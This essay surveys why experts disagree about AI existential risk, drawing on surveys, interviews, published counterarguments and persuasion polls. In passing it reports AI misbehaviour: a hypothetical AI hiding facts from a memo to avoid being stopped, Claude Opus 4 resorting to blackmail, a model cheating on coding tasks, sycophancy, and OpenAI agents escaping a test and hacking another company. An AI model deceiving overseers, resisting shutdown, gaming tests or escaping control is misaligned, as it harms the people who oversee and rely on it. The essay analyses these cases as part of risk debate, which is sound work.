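*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in AI. Field approached about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and estimates that 10 per cent responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

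Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 transcripts of Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers. He turned the top nine into statements, some of them favourable to safety concerns. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share who agreed and the average rating in each group.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety | Academic | Industry |
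|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
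| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

None of the sceptical statements had majority support, but the low figure for existing paradigms suggests that doubt about current methods may be more common than agreement with any of them. The figures for safety researchers need particular caution because they probably come from seven people, as all nine averages are multiples of one-seventh.

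The answers also show that people use the word "concern" loosely. Since 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought such risks overstated, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, but an advocate who hears only the first will misjudge someone who holds both.

Field finds that the answers fall into two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to say that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner and know less about the safety literature. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

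The clusters are weaker evidence in favour of a standard text than they seem. Field built his diagram from the five statements that correlated most strongly, which makes opinions look more neatly grouped than they are. Two of those five (that the risks are overstated, and that researchers should be concerned) express a level of worry without giving a reason for it, so part of the finding is that unworried people tend to accept reasons for not worrying. The two clusters may also be opposite ends of one scale. And the diagram includes any correlation of 0.25 or more. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in another, so two people in the tool camp can still disagree about a good deal.

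### Does unfamiliarity explain the scepticism?

Field himself suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature rather than from disagreeing with it, which would favour a standard text even more strongly. He writes in his abstract that only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results that is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little.

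Respondents who knew the term were less likely to believe that future AIs will be tools without goals (29 per cent, compared with 41 per cent of those who didn't). The gap was wider for scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of those familiar with it, 15 per cent thought we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

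These correlations cannot show that ignorance causes the lack of concern. Researchers who are already worried have a reason to read about the subject and will pick up its vocabulary. Expecting AGI soon may make someone both more worried and better read. The safety researchers know the terms because of their jobs and are also the most worried, so even a few of them could produce some of the pattern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also only −0.23. People can also hold the idea without knowing the term. Half the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them barely knew the phrase.

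A better test is to give people something to read and see whether they change their minds. Field did this too. Survey software assigned each participant one of four short texts at random:

- an excerpt from the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the fears about alignment;
- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which deals mostly with other technologies;
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future;
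- a *Wired* article on preventing the malicious use of AI, with no mention of AGI or extinction, as a baseline.

Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the data were too weak to show that any text had an effect. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four texts.

Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust and that people may be defensive about them. The experiment was too small to show whether he is right. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about a full point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after can detect smaller differences, but how much smaller depends on how steady the answers are. The texts were also a poor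 test of Field's explanation, because he chose them to compare styles of argument, not to teach the concepts his respondents lacked.

### Different reasons for the same doubt

Interviews can reveal objections that a survey with nine fixed statements would miss. Field drew on the largest set of interviews. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all had submitted papers to NeurIPS or another large machine-learning conference the year before. Gates recruited them by cold e-mail without mentioning AI safety. Very few people replied, which Gates thought had biased the sample towards friendly people.

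Gates asked the researchers whether two arguments were valid. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. In one example, an AI running a company notices that its plans fail whenever people stop it, so it leaves awkward facts out of the memo they must approve.

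Researchers who rejected the first argument gave quite different reasons:

- Developers will solve the problem in the ordinary course of building AI.
- Testing will catch faults before release.
- Nobody will design an objective that causes the trouble.
- Perfect alignment is unnecessary.
- People have alignment problems with each other too, and the world survives them.

They mostly answered the second argument by saying that designers would not create such an incentive, or that people or other AIs would monitor the system. Twenty-two per cent thought AGI would never arrive, usually because they could not see current progress leading to it.

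Responses to the two arguments give a rough measure of how closely sceptical beliefs are related. About 58 per cent of those who answered accepted the first argument at some point in the conversation, and about 60 per cent accepted the second. Among the academics, who made up most of the sample, 44 per cent accepted both. That figure would be about 35 per cent if the two judgements were independent, and close to 58 if they always went together. So the judgements were related, but many people accepted one argument and rejected the other.

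Many researchers took more than one position within an hour. Fifty-five called the first argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. Some of this may be coding error, since one person did most of the coding and nobody checked all of it. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that each sceptic has a settled objection that a good listener can discover.

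Other people accept the arguments, or don't much care about them, but think something else matters more. Seventeen of Gates's interviewees were more worried about people misusing AI, and eleven thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Field's nine statements don't include this view, but it appeared when he asked people to write down the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One respondent said the pressing danger was unethical corporations, and another pointed to slow harms such as growing inequality and fake news. Proving that AGI would seek power would not directly answer either of them, because they are disputing which danger deserves attention.

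The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* shows how far the list can run. It sorts sceptical positions into five groups, according to whether they hold that:

1. superintelligence will not arrive, or not for a very long time;
2. it will be unable to defeat humanity;
3. it will not want to;
4. people will solve the problem in time;
5. a takeover by AI would be a good thing.

One commenter counted around 50 separate positions in it, but others still could not find their own. One of them argued that it is a mistake to talk about what an AI "wants", because people design these systems to answer questions. Another suggested that an AI might keep humans alive as workers or as something to trade with aliens.

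Public opinion is even less orderly. The taxonomy cites a British poll that asked people why they put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent. About a third said AI could not defeat humanity and about a third said it would not want to, but 61 per cent said something else would destroy civilisation first. Respondents may have believed this, or they may have ticked whatever looked plausible. Either way, few advocates of a standard argument would have thought to answer that objection first.

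Even informed critics of the same argument find very different faults in it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, divides the case into three claims: superhuman AIs will pursue goals, the goals will be bad, and AIs with bad goals will take control of the future. She lists gaps in each claim but says that someone may be able to fill them.

Against the first claim, she argues that a system can be useful without pursuing its goal by every available means. She imagines a house-tidying robot built from a huge number of if-then rules. It would reliably tidy the house but would have no tendency to look for strange new ways of doing it or to make itself more single-minded. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways, and buyers of AI might feel the same.

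Grace answers the second by comparing values with faces. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, since leaving out just one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks badly wrong, yet image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave out the nose. Similarly, a system that learns values from a great deal of data may get them slightly but not catastrophically wrong.

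Against the third, she argues that humans' power comes more from shared knowledge and cooperation than from individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. An AI somewhat cleverer than one person should not be expected to outdo a whole society.

To answer the robot example, an advocate has to describe the kinds of system that training and markets will favour. To answer the face example, the advocate needs evidence on how well learned values hold up in new situations. The Manhattan Project example requires the advocate to explain how many AIs there will be and how they will work together.

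### How many texts would it take?

The evidence suggests that sceptics share a general attitude, which Field's survey picks up, but give many different reasons for it. Those reasons fall into a handful of groups. The taxonomy has five groups and Grace has three, and most of the reasons Gates heard fit either scheme. A text with one good section for each group would reach many more people than a text built around a single objection. But it would be long, and most readers would have to get through several sections meant for other people.

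Neither surveys nor lists can settle which objection, if any, is a person's sticking point, because people can agree with an objection without resting their view on it. Suppose a sceptic sees four independent reasons why AI might not kill everyone, and thinks each has a 50 per cent chance of being right and would be sufficient on its own. She puts the risk at one in sixteen, about 6 per cent. If an advocate completely refutes one of the reasons, her estimate rises only to one in eight. She has no single sticking point, for the same reason that Bensinger's believer with many lines of evidence has none. According to the taxonomy, weaker versions of several positions can combine in this way, although many sceptics do rest their view on one issue.

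Some of the objections people state may not be the reason they are sceptical. In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon gave the statement about turning AIs off an average rating of 3.4, and people who never wanted it built gave it 1.8. Some people may want AGI because they believe AIs can be turned off, but others may believe this because they want AGI, and a rebuttal would just lead them to look for another reason.

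### Have the objections changed?

Yudkowsky was describing people close to one funder of safety work when he wrote in 2021 that new sticking points had replaced the old ones. Most researchers had not made that shift. Years later, 42 per cent of Field's respondents still said AGI was too far away to worry about, and 37 per cent said AIs would be tools without goals. An advocate who assumes that everyone has moved on to the newer disputes will quickly lose these people's attention.

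Progress in AI also makes new objections possible. Grace's point about faces depended on image generators that worked. After chatbots arrived, a commenter on the taxonomy argued that people can build tool AI of nearly human ability because they already have. Later systems can weaken such objections. For each gap in the argument, Grace described what the world might look like if the gap mattered. In one description, most demand is for systems like GPT and the image generator DALL-E, which turn inputs into outputs without trying to bring anything about, and the few highly agentic systems are a small part of the economy.

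In the summer of 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, without either company knowing at first. The incident should trouble anyone who had assumed that AIs are passive tools, or that their makers would notice bad behaviour in time to switch them off. It is much less relevant to someone who thinks AI could never overpower humanity, and it doesn't show that training can produce an agent by accident, because developers had built these systems to act.

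We do not know whether people changed their objections. The expert evidence is too old to help, since Field published before the break-in and Gates's interviews predate ChatGPT. Recent polls of the American public measure worry rather than objections. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39 per cent said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August. That rise could easily be chance, given 1,277 respondents and assuming a similar number in August. The poll also closed on 20 September, after an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the danger to humanity and large AI companies had called for a slowdown, so even a clear rise would have had several possible causes.

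YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Other polls find smaller divisions. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a mid-September Politico poll, 17 per cent of Americans, on the right and left alike, said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. A further 20 per cent saw a significant risk, with the left more worried than the right. An advocate might reasonably guess from the YouGov figures that conservatives now have different objections from liberals, but the figures don't show what those objections are.

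An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, gives the best clue to which step of the argument the public now doubts. It found that 73 per cent of Americans see a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33 per cent see a high risk of human extinction. At least 40 per cent must therefore see the first risk as high but not the second. Some of them probably have human criminals in mind, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that more Americans worry about people using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own. The rest seem to accept that AI systems may break into secure computers but doubt that this leads to everyone's death. Persuading them would take an argument about how break-ins could lead to extinction, rather than another story about a break-in.

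## Can a case that changes with the listener be tested?

Sceptics doubt the risk for many reasons, so an advocate has good cause to give different people different arguments. But an advocate who can always switch arguments may never have to admit that the case has failed, and a critic who wants to check the case will not know where to start.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, make this complaint about the AI safety community as a whole in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They want a standard argument to answer, and they say that the nearest thing to one, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, contains no theory that data could refute. These are separate charges, since a standard argument could be impossible to test and a scattered set of essays could contain many claims that anybody can check.

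### Which text should a critic answer?

Barnett had earlier asked the members of an online forum for the best single article arguing that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 10 per cent. He had thought of answering Carlsmith's report, but Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent seemed too low to represent the people he disagreed with. Carlsmith later raised the estimate, and Barnett could not tell whether he had done so because of new arguments or because he had come to find the old ones stronger.

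One person warned Barnett that the search would be disappointing, because people in the field expect such different things to go wrong. Others suggested a catalogue of AI risks, a series of essays on why this may be the most important century, and Yudkowsky's list. A safety researcher thought no existing article was both comprehensive and reasonably up to date. Barnett said he would settle for answering several pieces.

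He had a dozen disagreements to write about, including whether humanity gets only one try at aligning AGI and whether AIs would band together against people. He accepted much that other sceptics deny, such as that AIs will pursue goals and will eventually be able to defeat humanity. But he did not know which disagreements readers would think most important, since that depended on the audience. Yudkowsky, on the other side of the debate, had described the same problem.

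People who share the worry have noticed the gap too. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung observes that warnings of extreme risk have typically come without systematic arguments, and he offers his four premises as one. Grace, who wrote out the basic case before criticising it, mentions "the countless writings on this topic that I haven't read".

One reply is that a critic can read several texts and answer the best version of the argument, as scholars routinely do. Some readers of the Mechanize essay who found the book weak thought they could mend its arguments with ideas from elsewhere, and wished that Barnett and his colleagues had tried. But a critic who mends an argument may end up refuting a position that nobody holds. For example, a critic might replace the book's claim that AIs will have alien preferences with the milder claim that their preferences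 will differ from ours. The milder claim is easier to defend, since people's preferences also differ and one person with power over everybody else would be frightening enough. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue for alien preferences, and could fairly say that the critic had not answered their argument.

The complaint that there is nothing to respond to is therefore overstated. Bensinger, Carlsmith and Dung had all published numbered premises or estimates by November 2025, and Barnett knew Carlsmith's report. He and his colleagues have a stronger point if they mean that refuting any one of these texts settles little, because few people have said that their own view depends on it. Advocates could easily fix this by each naming the text they are willing to defend and the premises they would change.

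### What would count against the case?

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory with consequences for existing AI systems, and they call a theory about future superintelligence alone "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't need to see a hostile superintelligence before they will believe in one. They found that the book's main chapter on misalignment contains a roughly 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, but effectively no research on real models.

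Yudkowsky has answered complaints of this kind by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way. That is true in some fields. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will survive for an hour is less than one in a billion billion. An amateur playing a top chess program can be sure of losing without predicting any of the moves.

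We trust these predictions because the theories behind them have passed other tests. Physicists have measured many half-lives, and the chess program has a long record of wins. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it will be next month, even if she can't say what colour it is. So it would be unfair to demand that Yudkowsky predict the date of AGI or the design of the next chatbot. But if he has a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals, he ought to be able to use it to predict something about existing AIs.

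Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence of this sort in the book's online appendix, which lists six kinds of bad behaviour by real systems. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, an earlier Claude model regularly cheated on coding tasks, and ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update. They argue that we should expect such behaviour if AIs have "alien drives", but not if it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are distinctly human, and also rare.

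Both pairs of claims can be true, because each side compares the theory of alien drives with a different alternative. The six cases count against the view that niceness comes easily, but they do little to show whether an AI's drives are alien or human-like, since either kind could lead to blackmail or cheating. Barnett and colleagues find human-like motives reassuring, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar. Many readers would not feel safe with either. To learn whether the drives are alien or human-like, someone would have to name in advance a behaviour that only one of the two theories predicts.

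Each side also discounts the evidence that suits its opponents. Yudkowsky and Soares think friendly behaviour shows little about a model's motives, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of trying to poison everyone. The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody has trained the colleague to seem generous. But Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the strange behaviour that people can bring out with jailbreaks, inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. Barnett and colleagues dismiss that evidence because they see no reason to think that superintelligent AIs will face inputs chosen to mislead them.

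Under probability theory, if bad behaviour by an AI would make a person more confident in a theory, good behaviour has to make them less confident. The more they expected bad behaviour, the more their confidence should fall. Suppose someone is 50 per cent confident that training produces alien drives, and would rise to 80 per cent if a certain model behaved viciously in a test. Good behaviour should lower their confidence to about 47 per cent if they thought there was a 10 per cent chance of vicious behaviour, and to 20 per cent if they thought the chance was 50 per cent.

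An advocate can therefore treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence without contradiction, provided the theory gave little reason to expect anything worse. But the advocate cannot then tell another listener that the theory predicts bad behaviour. One danger of fitting the case to the listener is that someone who hears only one of these conversations cannot notice the conflict.

In the Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also think experience counts against it. They write that the theory would "most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, yet the millions of people who use AIs every day rarely if ever catch one doing so. These two claims are in tension, because a theory that fits every observation can't also conflict with this one. They probably mean that the theory had a natural prediction and its defenders disowned that prediction when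 it failed. But a defender can reply that an AI too weak to win has no reason to reveal its plans, so the absence of open plots is a weak test of the theory.

Another of the book's claims is specific enough to dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that the ideas must work on the first try once it is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft is in that range, since nobody could easily shut it down and it could not easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through the same range, giving people time to notice and correct problems. They also point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

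The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents happened after they wrote this, and each side can cite it. It fits the claim that serious failures will occur while people can still learn from them, but it also shows that years of corrections had not prevented a serious failure. Further experience could show whether repeated correction keeps pace as AIs grow stronger. It could not directly show what happens once an AI can defeat everyone, which is the part of the claim that matters most to Yudkowsky and Soares.

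### Many arguments for one conclusion

In "On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom", the blogger 1a3orn objects to the sheer number of arguments. SE Gyges concludes from the essay, in *Against doom and pause AI*, that people seem to believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is compelling than because of any particular argument. Gyges also thinks the essay makes a good case that having many arguments is not in itself a merit. Erdil similarly suspects that people who fear AI started from their conclusion. He says they reach it by very different routes, whereas economists who oppose tariffs all give roughly the same few reasons.

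However, cumulative cases are normal in science and history. Biologists infer from fossils, anatomy and DNA that living things share ancestors. A historian may date a battle from letters, coins and a burnt layer of soil, and discrediting one coin would not refute the date. Erdil's tariff example also favours his argument, because economists have centuries of data on tariffs and nobody has any on superintelligence. Sceptics are no more united. Some think alignment will be easy, and others think it will be hard but that people can control misaligned AIs anyway. If varied arguments were a sign of motivated reasoning, they would count against sceptics too.

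The comparison with biology sets a standard, though. Separate lines of argument support each other only if each could have failed and somebody would have reported the failure. DNA, for example, could have implied a different family tree from the one anatomists had drawn, and biologists would have noticed. Bensinger says that his view rests on many lines of evidence, but a critic can't tell from that which of them have been at risk of failing.

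Gyges tries to meet this standard from the sceptical side. *Against doom and pause AI* is mostly a reading list, and Gyges chose items that overlap as little as possible and would each considerably strengthen the case for doom if proved wrong. Gyges also names the weakest item, the claim that AI will keep needing enormous amounts of energy. Advocates could publish the same sort of list without dropping any of their arguments, and critics would then know how much refuting each one would weaken the case.

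Without something like this, a critic has only poor targets to choose from. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a post by someone who puts the risk at 2 to 20 per cent, sorts the arguments into two groups. The bad ones are long lists of claims, and Yudkowsky's is "almost the canonical example" because nobody has arranged it into a single logical argument. The weak ones start from very general claims, such as that AGI will be powerful and powerful systems can do unpredictable things. The classification is harsh, but the trade-off is real. A general claim is hard to deny but supports only a mild conclusion, while a long list supports a stronger one but leaves the critic unsure which entries matter. Yudkowsky's defence in *AGI Ruin*, that readers vary, is a good reason to include many entries, but it doesn't explain why he could not mark the most important ones.

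Critics sometimes also overstate the conclusion they are arguing against. Gyges argues against the belief that AI will "inevitably" kill everyone. In the comments, one reader objected that most people who fear doom think it is likely, not inevitable. Another called this moving the goalposts and quoted Yudkowsky to show that at least one prominent person does think it inevitable. But in that quote Yudkowsky calls everyone's death "the most likely result", which is a weaker claim.

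The word "doom" makes such mistakes easy. *Varieties of Doom* describes it as a seven-way motte-and-bailey. In an ordinary motte-and-bailey, someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one afterwards. With "doom", people can move between seven kinds of bad outcome, and someone who stops believing in one may transfer the worry to another. A critic who shows that AI will not kill everybody may then hear that the real fear was permanent loss of control. Both fears may be reasonable, but the advocate should say at the start which one the argument is about.

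### When the reasons change and the conclusion does not

Tom Adamczewski and Ben Garfinkel have both observed that the arguments for AI risk have shifted over the years. Gyges gives the example of "foom", a scenario often discussed before 2022 in which an AI, perhaps starting on a computer in someone's basement, improves itself so fast that it soon outclasses the whole of society. Modern AI needs too much electricity and hardware to be trained in a basement. Gyges argues that anyone whose fear rested partly on that scenario should now be less afraid, and sees no sign that they are. Conveying human values to language models also turned out to be fairly easy, which Gyges thinks should have reduced people's fear too.

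One commenter agreed that the usual scenario has changed. It now looks more like *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which the danger comes from a leading company's AIs, which gradually become misaligned in ways that are very hard to notice. One of the forecast's two endings is still human extinction.

Changing one's reasons for a conclusion is not always a fault. Alfred Wegener was right that continents move, although the forces he proposed were far too weak to move them. But geologists accepted his conclusion decades later because of new evidence from surveys of the sea floor, not because he had another mechanism to offer.

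Suppose someone sees two independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 30 per cent chance, so the total risk is 51 per cent. If one route is closed, the risk falls to 30 per cent. The person may then discover a third independent route, also at 30 per cent, and go back to 51. But if they knew about the third route all along, their original figure should have been about 66 per cent, and closing one route should have lowered it to 51.

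So the complaint is fair when people have dropped an argument without changing their estimate or explaining why. It is hard to say how many people have done this, because someone could, without being inconsistent, become less afraid of a basement AI but more afraid because capable systems arrived sooner than expected, and end up with the same estimate. Outsiders could tell the two cases apart if people kept dated records of their estimates and reasons, but most people report only the estimate.

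### Picking the best of ten arguments

Fitting the case to the listener may make it more persuasive but weaker as evidence. The numbers in this section are again invented. Suppose a listener finds an argument for some conclusion convincing 40 per cent of the time if the conclusion is true, and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. If she hears one argument at random and finds it convincing, her odds should double, because that reaction is twice as likely if the conclusion is true. If she began at 10 per cent, or odds of one to nine, she moves to two to nine, or about 18 per cent.

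Now suppose the speaker has ten independent arguments, knows the listener well, and uses only the one most likely to convince her. The speaker fails only if all ten would have failed. The chance of that is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent, if the conclusion is true, and 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 10.7 per cent, if it is false. The speaker therefore succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time if the conclusion is true and 89.3 per cent of the time if it is false. The ratio is only 1.11, so although the listener finds the argument just as convincing as before, it should raise her probability for the conclusion only from 10 per cent to about 11.

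She would learn much more by hearing all ten and counting, as the last two rows of the table show.

| What the listener observes | Odds multiplied by | New probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One random argument convinces her | 2 | 18% |
| The best of ten convinces her | 1.11 | 11% |
| Even the best of ten fails | 0.056 | 0.6% |
| She hears all ten, and four convince her | 2.85 | 24% |
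| She hears all ten, and two convince her | 0.40 | 4% |

This gives some support to long lists such as Yudkowsky's, because readers can see the entries that fail to convince them as well as those that do. It also supports the critics' wish for a complete statement of the case. But whoever writes a fixed text chooses arguments too. Someone who has been explaining AI risk for twenty years will have dropped the arguments that audiences found unconvincing, and a reader of the finished book can't see which ones were left out.

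The discount matters when the listener is convinced mainly because she cannot find a flaw in the argument, as a newcomer to this subject often will be. If she can check each step and knows that the premises are true, how the speaker chose the argument makes no difference. The numbers would also change if the ten arguments shared an assumption, since the speaker would gain less by choosing among them and the listener would learn less by counting them.

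### When the listener picks the point

Answering objections is different. The replies still vary with the listener, but she chooses what the speaker must defend, so the speaker can't avoid the weak parts of the case. Suppose she names the claim she finds least believable, and the speaker has a convincing answer 40 per cent of the time if the conclusion is true and 20 per cent if it is false. A convincing answer again doubles her odds, raising her probability from 10 per cent to 18, while a failure lowers it to about 8. Convincing answers to three independent objections would multiply her odds by eight, raising her probability to 47 per cent.

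This works only if the speaker answers the objection the listener actually has. Yudkowsky's wrong guesses about Ngo in 2021 show how easily a speaker can miss it. Similarly, in the comments under MIRI's essay *The Problem*, one commenter guessed that a critic's crux was the practical question of whether to prepare for worlds with a three-year window for safety work or to try for a pause. The critic, who was complaining that the argument had missing steps, replied that this was "not my crux at all". If the critic had not corrected the guess, a good defence of pausing AI could have been mistaken for an answer to the objection.

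The speaker can also choose among several replies to the same objection, which brings back some of the selection problem. With five independent replies, each with the same chances as before, success multiplies the listener's odds by only about 1.4. The listener can guard against this by saying beforehand what a satisfactory answer would have to show. For example, she might say that an experiment in which an AI hid its aims would convince her that an AI could do so, but an analogy with human liars would not. Whether such an experiment exists is a matter of fact, so a skilful speaker has less room to substitute something that merely sounds good.

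A public record of the conversation, such as the one between Yudkowsky and Ngo, also helps. If an advocate answers each sceptic in private, nobody can check whether the answers contradict each other.

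## Do standard arguments and texts change readers' minds?

A fixed text is bound to miss many readers' objections, but it could still persuade enough people to be worth writing. Researchers have tested this by asking people how likely or worrying they think an AI catastrophe is, giving them something to read or watch, and asking again. Most of these tests are small, and most date from before 2025, when people had heard much less about AI than they have now.

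### Ten arguments and a text about music

The most direct test is a poll that Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran in September 2024 for AI Impacts, Grace's research group. It tested the ten short arguments they had written for *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, each consisting of a few claims followed by one to three counterarguments. Grace and Young warn that the arguments often share scenarios and evidence, so readers should not count them as ten independent reasons for concern. The right-hand column shows roughly how well each argument raised people's estimates in the poll.

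| Argument | In brief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | People whom AI makes far more powerful may choose futures that most others would find catastrophic | Among the best |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands | Among the best |
| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices | Among the best |
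| Second species | Humans dominate other animals because of superior abilities, and AI will dominate humans in the same way | Middle |
| Competent non-aligned agents | AIs will have goals that conflict with human welfare, and will gain the power to achieve them | Middle |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AIs that make them better | Middle |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand how their systems work inside, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm | Poor |
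| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify the kind of competition that can leave everyone worse off | Poor |
| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, and large effects tend to bring large risks | Poor |
| Expert opinion | AI researchers, forecasters and other experts often give extinction or disempowerment a substantial probability | Worst |

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace describes four rounds of polling with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. AI Impacts recruited them through Positly, an online service that finds survey participants, and required only that they be in America. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability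 again. Ten of the texts were the arguments in the table. The other was a control. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its text was only about how AI might contribute a great deal to making music.

In the main round, 65 per cent of people gave the same probability before and after reading, 20 per cent raised it, and 15 per cent lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points for the ten real arguments.

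That is a small rise, and the texts' real effect may be smaller. Of the 500 people, about 100 raised their answer and 75 lowered it. If the texts had no effect, and people who changed their answer were equally likely to move either way, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7 per cent of the time. The poll therefore gives little reason to expect much from a one-paragraph argument, but because people read only a few sentences, it doesn't show what a long report or a book might do.

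The text about music makes the results harder to interpret. It ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates, as one would hope, but third from the top for how compelling people found it. All eleven texts had average ratings between 2 and 3 out of 5. One participant rated an argument 4, lowered their estimate from 26 per cent to zero, and left a comment that is hard to connect with either answer. Some people may have been rating how reasonable a text sounded, whatever it was about, and others may have clicked without much thought. When someone tells an advocate that an argument is compelling, that is therefore not a reliable sign that they have changed their mind.

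The poll was too small to settle whether the public can tell arguments from "random noise", though Grace called the result a blow to that idea. With eleven texts and 500 people, about 45 people read each text, and if a fifth of them went up, each text's position in the ranking depends on roughly nine people. "Competent non-aligned agents", the argument closest to the outline that Bensinger, Carlsmith and MIRI share, did less well than arguments about people misusing AI or losing control of events. That is suggestive, and it fits the CBS News finding that Americans worry more about misuse, but a second poll of this size could easily rank the real arguments differently.

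The appeal to expert opinion did worst, which surprised Grace because people so often use it in public to justify concern about extinction. A simple explanation is that the argument gave 5 per cent as an example of the experts' estimates, as a reader who commented on AI Impacts' results pointed out. Participants' own estimates had started at a mean of 24 per cent and a median of 11. Anyone who started at 24 per cent and trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimate, and the argument would then have counted as a failure even though they had understood it.

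The same thing could happen with some of the standard texts. Carlsmith's original estimate was 5 per cent, so a typical participant who found his report fully convincing would have become less worried. Whether a text raises or lowers someone's P(doom) depends on what they believed before reading it, so an advocate who assumes that everyone starts near zero will sometimes calm people who were already alarmed.

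People may not have meant those starting figures very seriously, though. The same commenter thought the world would look quite different if ordinary people really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. The answers also depended on how AI Impacts collected them. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider, and some chose from buttons that each covered a range. People with buttons gave substantially lower estimates at the start, perhaps because the buttons for "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made low answers seem acceptable. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. Grace was more puzzled that people with buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed, since one button covered everything from 5 to 25 per cent and a small change of mind should not have shown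 up.

To include the button answers in the average, Grace and Young replaced each range with something like its geometric mean, which for 5 to 25 per cent is about 11. Someone who believed 6 per cent and someone who believed 24 would therefore both count as 11. This imprecision matters because the whole effect is a little over one point. Grace called the poll "small and scrappy", said it involved no careful analysis or error checking, and invited others to examine the data or run better surveys.

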